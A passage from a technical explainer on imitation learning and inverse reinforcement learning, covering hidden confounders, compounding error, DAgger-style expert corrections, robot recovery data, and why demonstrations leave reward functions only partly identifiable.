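The noise causes a separate problem, because it affects the recorded states as well as the actions. A learner that simply clones from the history will treat some of the noise as part of the expert's policy. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at any step is unrelated to anything more than $k$ steps earlier. Their algorithm uses only this older history to predict how the situation would have developed, and fits the policy to those predictions. The older history serves as what economists call an instrumental variable, because it is related to the situation but unrelated to the noise.

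They also prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}_h) \leq T^2\left(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\right)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $\hat{\pi}_h$ is the learned policy and $T$ is the number of steps. The training error is $\varepsilon$, $\nu$ grows as older history becomes less informative about the present, and $c$ depends on the noise. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. Better training reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

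The experiments used 40 recordings of 500 steps each. In the ticket-pricing simulation, ordinary cloning did little better than setting prices at random, and adding history made almost no difference. A method that handled only the noise did better. The new method, which handled both kinds of hidden variable, came closest to the expert there and on three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in the pricing task it had nearly disappeared at 20 steps, because history that old contained little about the current season.

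These results depend on the strong assumptions that the noise adds to the expert's action and that someone knows roughly how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues warn that the first assumption often fails in healthcare, so the method would be a poor fit for the neonatal ward.

### Scaling up to longer tasks

Later researchers extended the backdoor criterion from one action to a sequence of actions, but applying it to a long task takes a lot of computation. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that computing the right inputs for a 2,000-step task took about four hours. They cut this to a few seconds by solving the problem for a short window and sliding the window along the task. The shortcut is valid if hidden influences fade within the window and the causal structure is the same at every step.

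In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze in a wind that nobody can observe. The expert, a trained policy, receives the robot's actual heading. The learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass helps predict the expert's turns, but when the wind changes, that relationship no longer holds and the learner steers into walls. The causal analysis excludes the compass from the learner's inputs. A second test uses a humanoid robot, earth tremors and a vibration sensor.

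The table gives the percentage of successful runs for ordinary cloning and for IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner also practises the task.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, sensor left out | IQ-Learn, all inputs | IQ-Learn, sensor left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 0 | 84.3 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 0 | 58.9 |
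| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Leaving out the misleading sensor helped the four-legged robot a great deal and the humanoid less. The learner still had no direct reading of which way the robot was facing, but it could no longer rely on a bad substitute, and the remaining inputs were enough for much of the task.

For practical purposes, the most worrying result is that an engineer who tested only before the wind changed would have had no warning. While conditions matched the demonstrations, the IQ-Learn policies that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and Tagor and colleagues found the same for two other methods they compared in this way.

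Dropping an input also means losing any useful information it carries. When the researchers made the compass only slightly unreliable, most of the methods that used it performed nearly as well as their compass-free versions in the medium maze, and one did slightly better. Whether to drop an input depends on how much conditions will change after training, which can't be learned from the demonstrations. The method also needs a correct causal diagram from the start.

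### Actions whose purpose is to find something out

Experts sometimes act to learn more, as when a driver glances in a mirror or a nurse who notices one worrying sign checks for others. The methods discussed so far, however, treat an expert's action as a response to what the expert already knows.

If a driver in fog thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hazard ahead and has no more information, the best choice under the losses used earlier is to brake, at an average loss of 0.9 units. A glance that showed whether there was a hazard would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth up to 0.9 units. The same glance is worth nothing to a driver who already knows the road is clear. The road and the car may be identical in both cases, and only the driver's belief differs. A reward function that scores only the road and the car gives the glance no value. Inverse reinforcement learning would then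 have to treat the glance as a mistake or, if mirror checks were among its features, infer that the driver values them for their own sake.

Researchers represent such actions by giving the learner a belief state, which summarises what the history implies about things it can't observe. *BEAC* (Tahara and Matsubara, 2025) tried this with a robot arm that digs a buried rock out of sand. An operator has to probe for the rock before digging, but the record shows only movements and forces, so the researchers programmed a simple search motion. The three operators watched the arm search, pressed a button when they thought they knew where the rock was, and then controlled the digging by hand. Each button press recorded when the operator's belief had become firm enough to act on.

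The learner estimated its own belief from past movements and forces, and learned both when to stop searching and how to dig. It removed the rock in 80 per cent of tests, compared with 5 per cent for plain cloning. Adding only the button presses raised cloning to 20 per cent, and adding only the belief estimates raised it to 15 per cent, so the learner needed both. The operators also found the work less mentally demanding with the automatic search. With ten demonstrations and ten tests per method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 80 and 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had programmed the search itself, so the learner did not learn how to search.

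Searching is especially hard to learn from an expert who doesn't need to search. In the lever game, the expert already knows the answer and rarely touches the other levers, while a learner without that knowledge has to try several. Similarly, a lorry driver who can see over a hedge pulls straight out of a junction. A car with a low camera would need to creep forward and look, which the lorry driver's demonstrations would never show.

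## Rare events and recoveries that demonstrations seldom contain

Demonstrations can also lack whole situations. Some are missing because they are rare, such as a tyre bursting at speed. Others would be common if the expert did not prevent them. A car soon drifts onto the verge if nobody steers it, but a competent driver constantly makes small corrections and so rarely has to steer back onto the road.

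### How many demonstrations it takes to see an event

If an event has probability $p$ in each episode (one complete run of the task) and episodes are independent, then $N$ demonstrations contain no example of it with probability $(1-p)^N$. For an event that happens in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, the probability that 500 demonstrations contain no example is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. A 95 per cent chance of at least one example requires $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000, demonstrations.

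Now suppose the event would happen in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, but the expert prevents it nine times in ten. It then happens in only 1 of every 10,000 demonstrations, so the engineer needs about 30,000 of them. One example is seldom enough to learn from, so the table also gives the number of demonstrations needed for ten.

| How often the event happens | Chance that 500 demonstrations contain none | Demonstrations for a 95% chance of one example | Demonstrations for a 95% chance of ten |
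|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 | 157,000 |

Once the learner works alone, it matters whether an event seldom appears in the demonstrations because it is rare for everyone or because the expert usually prevents it. A burst tyre is as rare for the learner as it was for the expert. But a learner without the expert's skill at prevention will meet the events the expert usually prevents up to ten times as often as the demonstrations contain them. Better experts widen this gap because they let fewer of these events happen during recording.

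The few problems that an expert fails to prevent are also a biased sample, probably made up of sudden or unusual ones. The learner will mostly get into ordinary trouble that the expert would have avoided early, and the data contain few examples of recovering from it.

### Compounding error

Suppose a car trained to imitate an expert driver drifts slightly to the right. The expert almost never drove that close to the edge of the road, so the car has few examples to follow and is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the training data. Researchers call this compounding error, and they call the underlying mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a learner reaches covariate shift.

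Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple argument for how bad this can get. An episode has $H$ steps, and each step done properly earns one unit of reward. At each step the learner makes its first mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, and after that it is lost and earns nothing. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, the learner loses $H-t+1$ units, so the expected loss is

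$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\leq\; \min\{H,\; \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and more steps to lose after one. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a learner that never recovers loses on average about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and about 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. A learner that recovered at the next step would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

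### Missing mass

The error rate $\varepsilon$ depends on how much data the learner has. Rajaraman and colleagues work this out for a task with a finite number of states and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Their cloned learner copies the expert wherever it has an example and does something arbitrary everywhere else. They prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat{\pi})\right] \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{H,\; \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}\right\}$$

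Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total reward, and $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the learner's, averaged over the possible sets of demonstrations. $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee.

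The fraction $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ comes from the missing mass, which is the total probability of the states that the expert visits but the data lack. A state with probability $p$ at a given step adds $p$ to the missing mass if all $N$ demonstrations miss it, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^N$. This is small for common states, because the data almost surely include them, and for extremely rare states, because the expert hardly ever visits them. It reaches a maximum of about $0.37/N$ when $p$ is about $1/N$. Summing this maximum over all states bounds the average missing mass by about $0.37\,|\mathcal{S}|/N$.

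In this setting, the learner copies every example perfectly and can go wrong only where it has no example, so its error rate is the missing mass. The factor $H^2$ then comes from compounding error.

Even when the missing mass is small, mistakes in the missing states can do serious harm, because missing mass measures only how often those states come up. For example, if an ordinary second of driving has a reward of 1 and a fatal crash has a reward of 0, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 barely changes the average reward, even though it may be the state the engineer cares about most.

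The missing mass also counts only states that the expert visits. A situation that the expert always prevents has probability zero in the demonstrations, so it adds nothing to that mass. The bound accounts for such situations only by assuming that a learner receives no reward after its first mistake.

### When asking the expert does not help

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that letting the learner try the task and ask the expert what to do does not help in the worst case. For any learner that can ask questions throughout $N$ episodes, there is some task on which it still falls short of the expert by an amount of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$.

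They construct such a task in their proof. In every state but one, only one action earns a reward, and it sends the learner to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode and learns nothing about the other states. Many of the states have a probability of about $1/N$, so $N$ episodes are bound to miss a substantial fraction of them.

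A learner that wants to gather information on this task should follow the expert's advice at every step, because once it departs from that advice it learns nothing more in that episode. An episode in which it always follows the advice is the same as a demonstration, so asking the expert questions teaches the learner no more than watching does.

If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, Rajaraman and colleagues can reduce the bound to the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this knowledge helps. In one of its examples, a learner reaches a state with no demonstrations. A cloned policy has no basis for choosing an action there, but a learner with a simulator can find an action that is likely to lead back to states where it knows what the expert did, even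 though nobody demonstrated the way back.

### DAgger

Most real mistakes can be corrected. A driver who drifts to the edge of the lane can steer back, so the expert's help is more useful in practice than in the worst case. The best-known method for using that help is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011.

One method first trains the learner by ordinary behaviour cloning, then has it attempt the task. The expert reviews the states the learner reached and, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, decides whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The engineer adds these answers to the original demonstrations, retrains the learner on all the data and repeats the process.

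If the learner drifts towards the verge, the next dataset includes states near the verge, each labelled with the expert's steering. DAgger can therefore collect examples of recovery even if the expert would not have drifted there. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which applies the method to agents built on language models, notes that it can reduce the growth of error from quadratic to linear in the task's length.

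How much it helps depends on how costly mistakes are to repair. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ the total if someone takes action $a$ first and the expert does the rest. A task is $\mu$-recoverable if

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) \leq \mu$$

for every state and action. In other words, one wrong action costs at most $\mu$ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, returned to the worst-case result with this assumption added. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the bound for DAgger in this case as $\mu|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, so $\mu$ has replaced one factor of $H$.

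*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares small example tasks that differ only in how long recovery takes. If the expert can recover within $k$ steps, DAgger's loss is of order $k\varepsilon H$. In the 100-step task above, with five steps to recover, that is a loss of about half a step instead of 4.9 steps. Cloning's loss can still be of order $\varepsilon H^2$ even when recovery takes a single step, because the learner has never seen that step. When recovery is impossible, every method can do as badly as cloning.

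These guarantees also require a learner that can do well on the states it visits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that they do not ensure good performance from limited data.

### Later theory on when correction pays

Later proofs gave cloning better guarantees than the $H^2$ bound. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) starts from a newer bound of order $R \log B / N$, where $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give and $B$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, one of which must be the expert's. The length of the task does not appear in this bound.

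The two bounds are consistent. If the expert may follow a different rule at every step and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|H}$ possible policies, so $\log B = |\mathcal{S}|H\log|\mathcal{A}|$. With $R = H$, the newer bound is again proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$. If the expert follows the same rule at every step, the bound has one less factor of $H$, because each step of a demonstration is then evidence about the rule used at all the others.

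If researchers measure expert effort in whole demonstrations, no interactive method improves on cloning in general. Li and Zhang instead count the expert's individual answers. Their version of DAgger asks the expert about one randomly chosen state per episode, and after $n$ answers the learner's shortfall is of order $\mu H \log B / n$. If each answer takes $C$ times as much effort as one recorded step of a demonstration, asking has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. For example, if an episode is worth up to $R = 1{,}000$ units and a single mistake loses at most $\mu = 10$, an answer would have to take about 100 times as much effort as a recorded step for cloning's guarantee to match.

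In tests on four simulated robots, the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states. The experts were programs, which respond instantly and without fatigue.

Asking the expert has a different benefit when the learner is too simple to copy the expert exactly. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, consider a learner that can't represent the expert's policy but can represent the value of each action. Such a learner can aim to match the expert's reward without making the same choices. It will then reach states that the expert does not, so it needs the expert's answers there. Viano and colleagues prove that with these answers the learner can match the expert's reward, and that no method restricted to recordings can do so without stronger assumptions. In their experiments, the advantage was largest when the learner's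 neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

Learning from demonstrations is harder still for robots, because they choose from a continuous range of movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a cloned policy's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert is simple. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for changing how engineers collect and use the data, since a better learning algorithm cannot remove the problem.

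Adding noise to the expert's actions is an easy way to record small deviations and the expert's responses to them. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that an earlier method, DART, reduces covariate shift this way. But no reasonable amount of noise will produce larger failures, such as a dropped tool.

### Corrections from people

DAgger is awkward for human experts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert has to indicate how to steer without being fully in control of the car. This is less safe, and the steering seems to respond late, which probably makes the expert's guidance worse. In their version, the expert watches, takes over when the car gets into trouble and hands back control afterwards. It did better than both DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulated and real driving.

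Supervising a robot constantly also takes a lot of human time. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks for help when a state looks unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The method judges familiarity by training several policies and checking whether they disagree.

### Recovering first and then correcting

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a large and widely used dataset of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68 per cent of the episodes contained at least one recovery, which they define as a return to a familiar earlier state, such as pulling a hanger out of a collar after a bad insertion. Corrections, which push the task forward from its current state, appeared in 16.58 per cent.

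Their method starts from a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. An operator with a virtual-reality controller watches the robot and takes over when failure seems close. The operator must bring the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current part of the task. The episode ends there because any later steps would start from states the operator helped create, rather than states the policy reaches alone. The software overlays a map of where the grippers went during the original demonstrations to show operators which states are familiar.

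Going back allows the robot to try again. If an attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and failures do no lasting damage, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that going back is also easier to learn than going forward. A hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt before an insertion, but has to be in exactly the right place after it.

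They tested three tasks on a real two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. They tested a fourth, assembling blocks, in simulation. They ran each policy 60 times on each real task and 100 times in simulation. One baseline was HG-DAgger, in which operators could intervene as they liked. The other was collecting more full demonstrations, which on the real robot they had the resources to do only for the shirt.

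| Shirt-hanging system | Human data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours | about 64% |

The claim that RaC needs a tenth of the data is based on this table, which compares systems that ran on different robots. Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by allowing a minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations, and they read GR-3's success rate off a diagram. On their own robot, where the comparison is fairer, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations did, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger. The training data included the robot's own successful runs, which did not count towards the human total.

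Even people who have just watched a robot fail tend to leave recovery out unless they are told to include it. When Hu and colleagues dropped the rule about recovering first in the simulated task, operators mostly carried on without doing so, and recovery fell from a third or more of the intervention data to between a quarter and a tenth.

Policies that made more recoveries also succeeded more often. But these policies came from successive rounds of training, and later ones had more data of every kind, which could also explain their success.

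### Staged failures and human hands

Hu and colleagues avoided staged failures, since an operator's idea of a mistake may differ from the mistakes a policy makes. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accepted that risk because staging is fast. A person wearing cameras on the head and wrists set up a failure, fixed it by hand and moved on to the next. This produced about 517 usable recoveries an hour, compared with 49 when an operator controlled a robot remotely.

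A hand does not move like a gripper, so the robot should not copy the hand directly. Ge and colleagues reduce each human recovery to four numbers that describe how large the remaining correction is and how it changes over a short period, but not its direction. The robot learns directions and contact from its own recoveries. A separate part of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and the four numbers influence its movements in proportion to that estimate. When the researchers left this influence on all the time, success from normal starting positions fell from 80 to 70 per cent.

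The four tasks were putting a brush into a tube, sweeping a table, fitting a disk into a groove and stacking cubes. Each figure below averages 80 trials, 20 per task. All policies learned from 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, plus the data listed.

| Added training data per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
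| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same recoveries, used by EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Policies trained only on successes never completed a task from a failed start, and adding 300 more successes made no difference. This happened even though the failures were mild. In the brush task, for example, the robot still held both the brush and the tube after a missed insertion.

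Adding 50 robot recoveries also doubled the robot data, and the main comparison has no policy trained on 100 robot successes. Some of the improvement from normal starts may therefore come from having more robot data. The extra data is less likely to explain the jump from 0 to 52.5 per cent.

Human recoveries supplemented robot recoveries well but were a poor substitute for them. Ge and colleagues counted ten human recoveries as equal to one robot recovery in their collection budget. With the same budget, 80 robot recoveries alone gave 60 per cent success from failed starts, while 50 robot and 300 human recoveries gave 85 per cent. Success fell to 75 per cent with 20 robot and 600 human recoveries.

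### Events that neither the expert nor the learner has met

Letting the learner practise is a good way to find failures that it causes itself, but is much less useful for finding events with outside causes. If a tyre bursts in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, 500 practice episodes have a 61 per cent chance of not including a burst, the same as 500 demonstrations. Testing is no better, since 60 trials have only about a 6 per cent chance of including one.

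Operators who take over also prevent some failures, as the expert does. RaC's operators step in when failure seems close, so the data contain recoveries from situations that are going wrong but few from situations that have already gone wrong. When a task is dangerous, operators have little choice but to step in before it fails.

People can only stage failures they have thought of. Ge and colleagues tested their robot on new examples of the types of failure in its training data, and they say that human recoveries do not replace robot data for qualitatively new recovery skills. Simulated failures also have to be thought of first, and the simulator must get their physics right. Even then, the demonstrations do not show how bad each of the states they omit would be. When no recording of a rare event exists, interviews about non-routine incidents can collect experts' memories of it. For example,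 a driver who had a tyre burst once in thirty years may still remember what the steering felt like and what worked.

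## Why the same behaviour fits many objectives

A courier can take three routes from a depot to a customer. Route A takes 10 minutes and avoids a school. Route B takes 15 minutes and passes the school. Route C takes 18 minutes and also avoids it. The courier takes Route A on every recorded trip.

The courier may only want to save time, or may also want to avoid the school and treat passing it as equivalent to losing another 60 minutes.

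| Route | Cost in minutes | Cost with the school penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 75 |
| C | 18 | 18 |

Route A has the lowest total in both columns, so observing more trips on A can't show which objective the courier has. If roadworks close A, a courier who counts only minutes takes B, while one who also counts the penalty takes C. A learner that wrongly inferred that only minutes matter would take B and drive past the school.

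The trips on A show that the penalty for passing the school is above minus five minutes, because a courier who enjoyed passing it enough to give up more than five minutes would have taken B. But the penalty could still be zero, 60 or 6,000 minutes. Once A closes, the choice of route depends on whether the penalty is above or below three minutes. This problem is called partial identifiability, and neither a better camera nor more trips on A would solve it.

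### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions a learner cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action, and ask which changes to $R(s,a,s')$ would leave the data unchanged.

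One such change is potential shaping. It attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and turns the reward function $R_1$ into

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, let $\Phi$ be 5 at a certain bridge and zero everywhere else, and ignore discounting. The courier now earns 5 on reaching the bridge and loses 5 on leaving it, so the total for the trip is unchanged. In general, everything between the start and the finish cancels, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This term is the same for every route.

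The other change is redistribution over next states. It alters the reward for particular outcomes of an action but preserves the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R_1(s,a,s')\right]$$

If the barrier at a level crossing is down half the time and waiting at it takes a courier 4 minutes, the crossing adds an average of 2 minutes to the trip. A reward function that subtracts one point per minute of delay therefore gives the crossing an average of −2. One that subtracts 14 points for a lowered barrier and adds 10 for a raised one gives the same average, so it would lead to the same choice of route.

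### What a learner can infer from choices

If the expert always acts optimally, and takes every optimal action at least some of the time, the learner can find out which actions are best in each state but not how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues express this with a function $\Psi(s)$, which serves as a new value for each state. A reward function $R_2$ fits the expert's policy if some $\Psi$ satisfies

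$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \leq \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the expert's optimal actions and no others. The courier's full policy would include what the courier does when A is closed. If that is to take C, the penalty is more than 3 minutes, but it could be 4 or 60.

A noisily rational expert reveals more about the reward function. If the learner knows $\beta$ and the exact action frequencies, it can use the log odds of two actions to calculate how much better one is than the other, as in the braking example. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward function is then determined up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a closely related result to continuous states and actions.

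With $\beta = 1$ per minute, a courier who counts only minutes takes B by mistake on about one trip in 150, while a courier with the 60-minute penalty practically never does. Unlimited data would separate the two objectives, but a learner would have to watch the first courier for about 450 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing B at least once. Even if B never appears, the courier may count only minutes and be more careful than the learner assumed. The frequency of trips on C could show how careful the courier is, since C scores the same under both objectives, but with $\beta = 1$ a courier takes C only about once in 3,000 trips.

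Systematic errors can be informative too. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks heading for the larger reward, and so shows which one it is.

Counting unknowns gives a sense of how much stays open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a variant of noisy rationality in which the expert gets a bonus for varying their actions. They prove that for any function $v(s)$ whatever, exactly one reward function produces the expert's policy and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

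$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[v(s')\right]$$

In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The other 100 are the values of the states, which the learner can set freely.

All this assumes that the learner knows the whole policy. Recordings of an optimal expert cover only the states the expert visits, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward elsewhere is almost unconstrained, provided that leaving the expert's path is no better than staying on it. A learner could assign a bonus of 1,000 minutes to some street on route B, as long as it also assigned a penalty of 1,000 minutes to turning into B. The courier's trips on A fit that reward function perfectly. But if a diversion puts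 the learner in the middle of route B, the penalty for turning in no longer affects its choices, while the bonus still does.

A noisily rational expert sometimes makes mistakes, so with enough demonstrations it would eventually visit every reachable state, which would close this gap. But some states are reached only through very rare mistakes, so this can take a very large number of demonstrations.

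### Moving to a different environment

Redistributing the reward does no harm as long as the barrier at the level crossing is down for the same share of the time. Suppose the learner moves to a town where the barrier is down only 10 per cent of the time, with a reward function that gives $+125.5$ for a raised barrier and $-129.5$ for a lowered one. In the first town, the average reward is $-2$, which is correct. In the second town, it is $+100$ when the true average is $-0.4$, so the learner will go out of its way to use the crossing.

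Any other number would have been just as easy to produce, because there are two equations, one for each town, and two unknown rewards, and such equations always have a solution if the probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any target values assigned to the states and actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and hits all of those targets in the new environment. This holds even with an infinite record of a noisily rational expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the learned reward in such cases as "essentially unconstrained" in the new environment.

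This strong result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the engineer restricts the reward to $R(s,a)$, redistribution is no longer possible. The learner would then assign 2 minutes to the crossing in both towns, which is wrong in the second but not wildly so. However, this restriction assumes something about the expert's objective that is false in this example, because the courier does mind whether the barrier is down.

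Potential shaping can still cause problems under the restriction. In the bridge example, arriving earns a bonus of 5 and leaving incurs a penalty of 5. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, the learner has to attach the bonus to an action, such as turning left at the church. In a town where turning left at the church leads somewhere else, the learner gets the bonus but never the penalty.

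### When the ambiguity is harmless

A learner does not need the true reward function if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, because it can then pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that for most kinds of data they consider, including an expert's policy, the ambiguity does not matter if the learner only has to act optimally in the same environment.

The courier example supports this as long as A stays open. The learner takes A under either objective, so an engineer would gain nothing from a week spent working out the penalty.

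But "the same environment" is a strict condition. The learner's vehicle is part of the environment, because it affects what each action leads to. If the learner rides an electric bicycle that covers B in 8 minutes, the two objectives lead to different routes even without roadworks. Closures are a less clear case, because an engineer could count them as rare states of the same environment. But then the learner needs to know the courier's policy in those states, which the trips on A don't show.

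The reply also weakens the reason for preferring inverse reinforcement learning to cloning, which was that a reward function might carry over to streets the expert never used. Cao and colleagues make the same point using the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted only to their past behaviour poorly predicts what they will do under a new policy.

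### Several environments and several experts

One recorded trip with A closed would distinguish the courier's two possible objectives, and trips during further disruptions would narrow the range of possible penalties. If the courier still prefers C to B when roadworks stretch C to 60 minutes, but switches to B when C takes 80, the penalty is between 45 and 65.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general for their model. Two experts who share a reward function but act in sufficiently different environments, or who discount the future at different rates, determine the reward function up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a test that an engineer can run. Each expert on their own leaves one free number per state, $v_1(s)$ for one and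 $v_2(s)$ for the other. But both must lead to the same reward:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{T_1}\left[v_1(s')\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_{T_2}\left[v_2(s')\right]$$

A grid with 100 cells and 4 actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. The reward function is known up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 199, leaving one degree of freedom. Rolland and colleagues tried this with two experts on such a grid. A random step replaced one expert's move 20 per cent of the time and the other's 40 per cent of the time. This difference was enough to recover the reward.

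Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. If the state includes the weather, which no action affects, a courier who loves rain and one who hates it will make identical deliveries. But a learner that can't affect the weather either doesn't need to know the courier's preference to act optimally. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker test for whether the known environments are enough to act optimally in a particular new one. In a simulated grid with changing wind, the reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts who had faced different winds were enough for a learner to act optimally under any other pattern of wind.

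These tests assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how a learner with only a finite number of demonstrations can fail. There are two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. In one training environment the expert's actions don't affect the next state, and in the other they affect it very slightly. The two environments pass the rank test. But because the expert's actions barely matter, it has little reason to prefer one action over another, so a reward function with the sign reversed fits the demonstrations almost perfectly. In an environment where actions do matter, a learner with that reversed reward tends to leave the second state whenever it can.

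Their remedy is to measure how different the environments are instead of asking whether they differ at all. The changes to the reward that an expert's behaviour cannot rule out form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, and each environment has its own. The more the two subspaces point in different directions, the smaller the set of changes that nearly fits both. If $\theta$ is the relevant angle between them and $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how imperfectly the learned reward explains the experts, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

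$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

An angle of 10 degrees makes this bound about 66 times as large as an angle of 90 degrees. The constant in front tends to be large, so the bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. In simulations, one expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward carried over better to a south wind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert carries over, with limited error, to environments close to that expert's own.

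The choice of environment can matter even when the expert works in only one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same kinds of cell in different layouts. A learner taught in one grid learns a reward that works in both, but teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can make the learner fail in the first.

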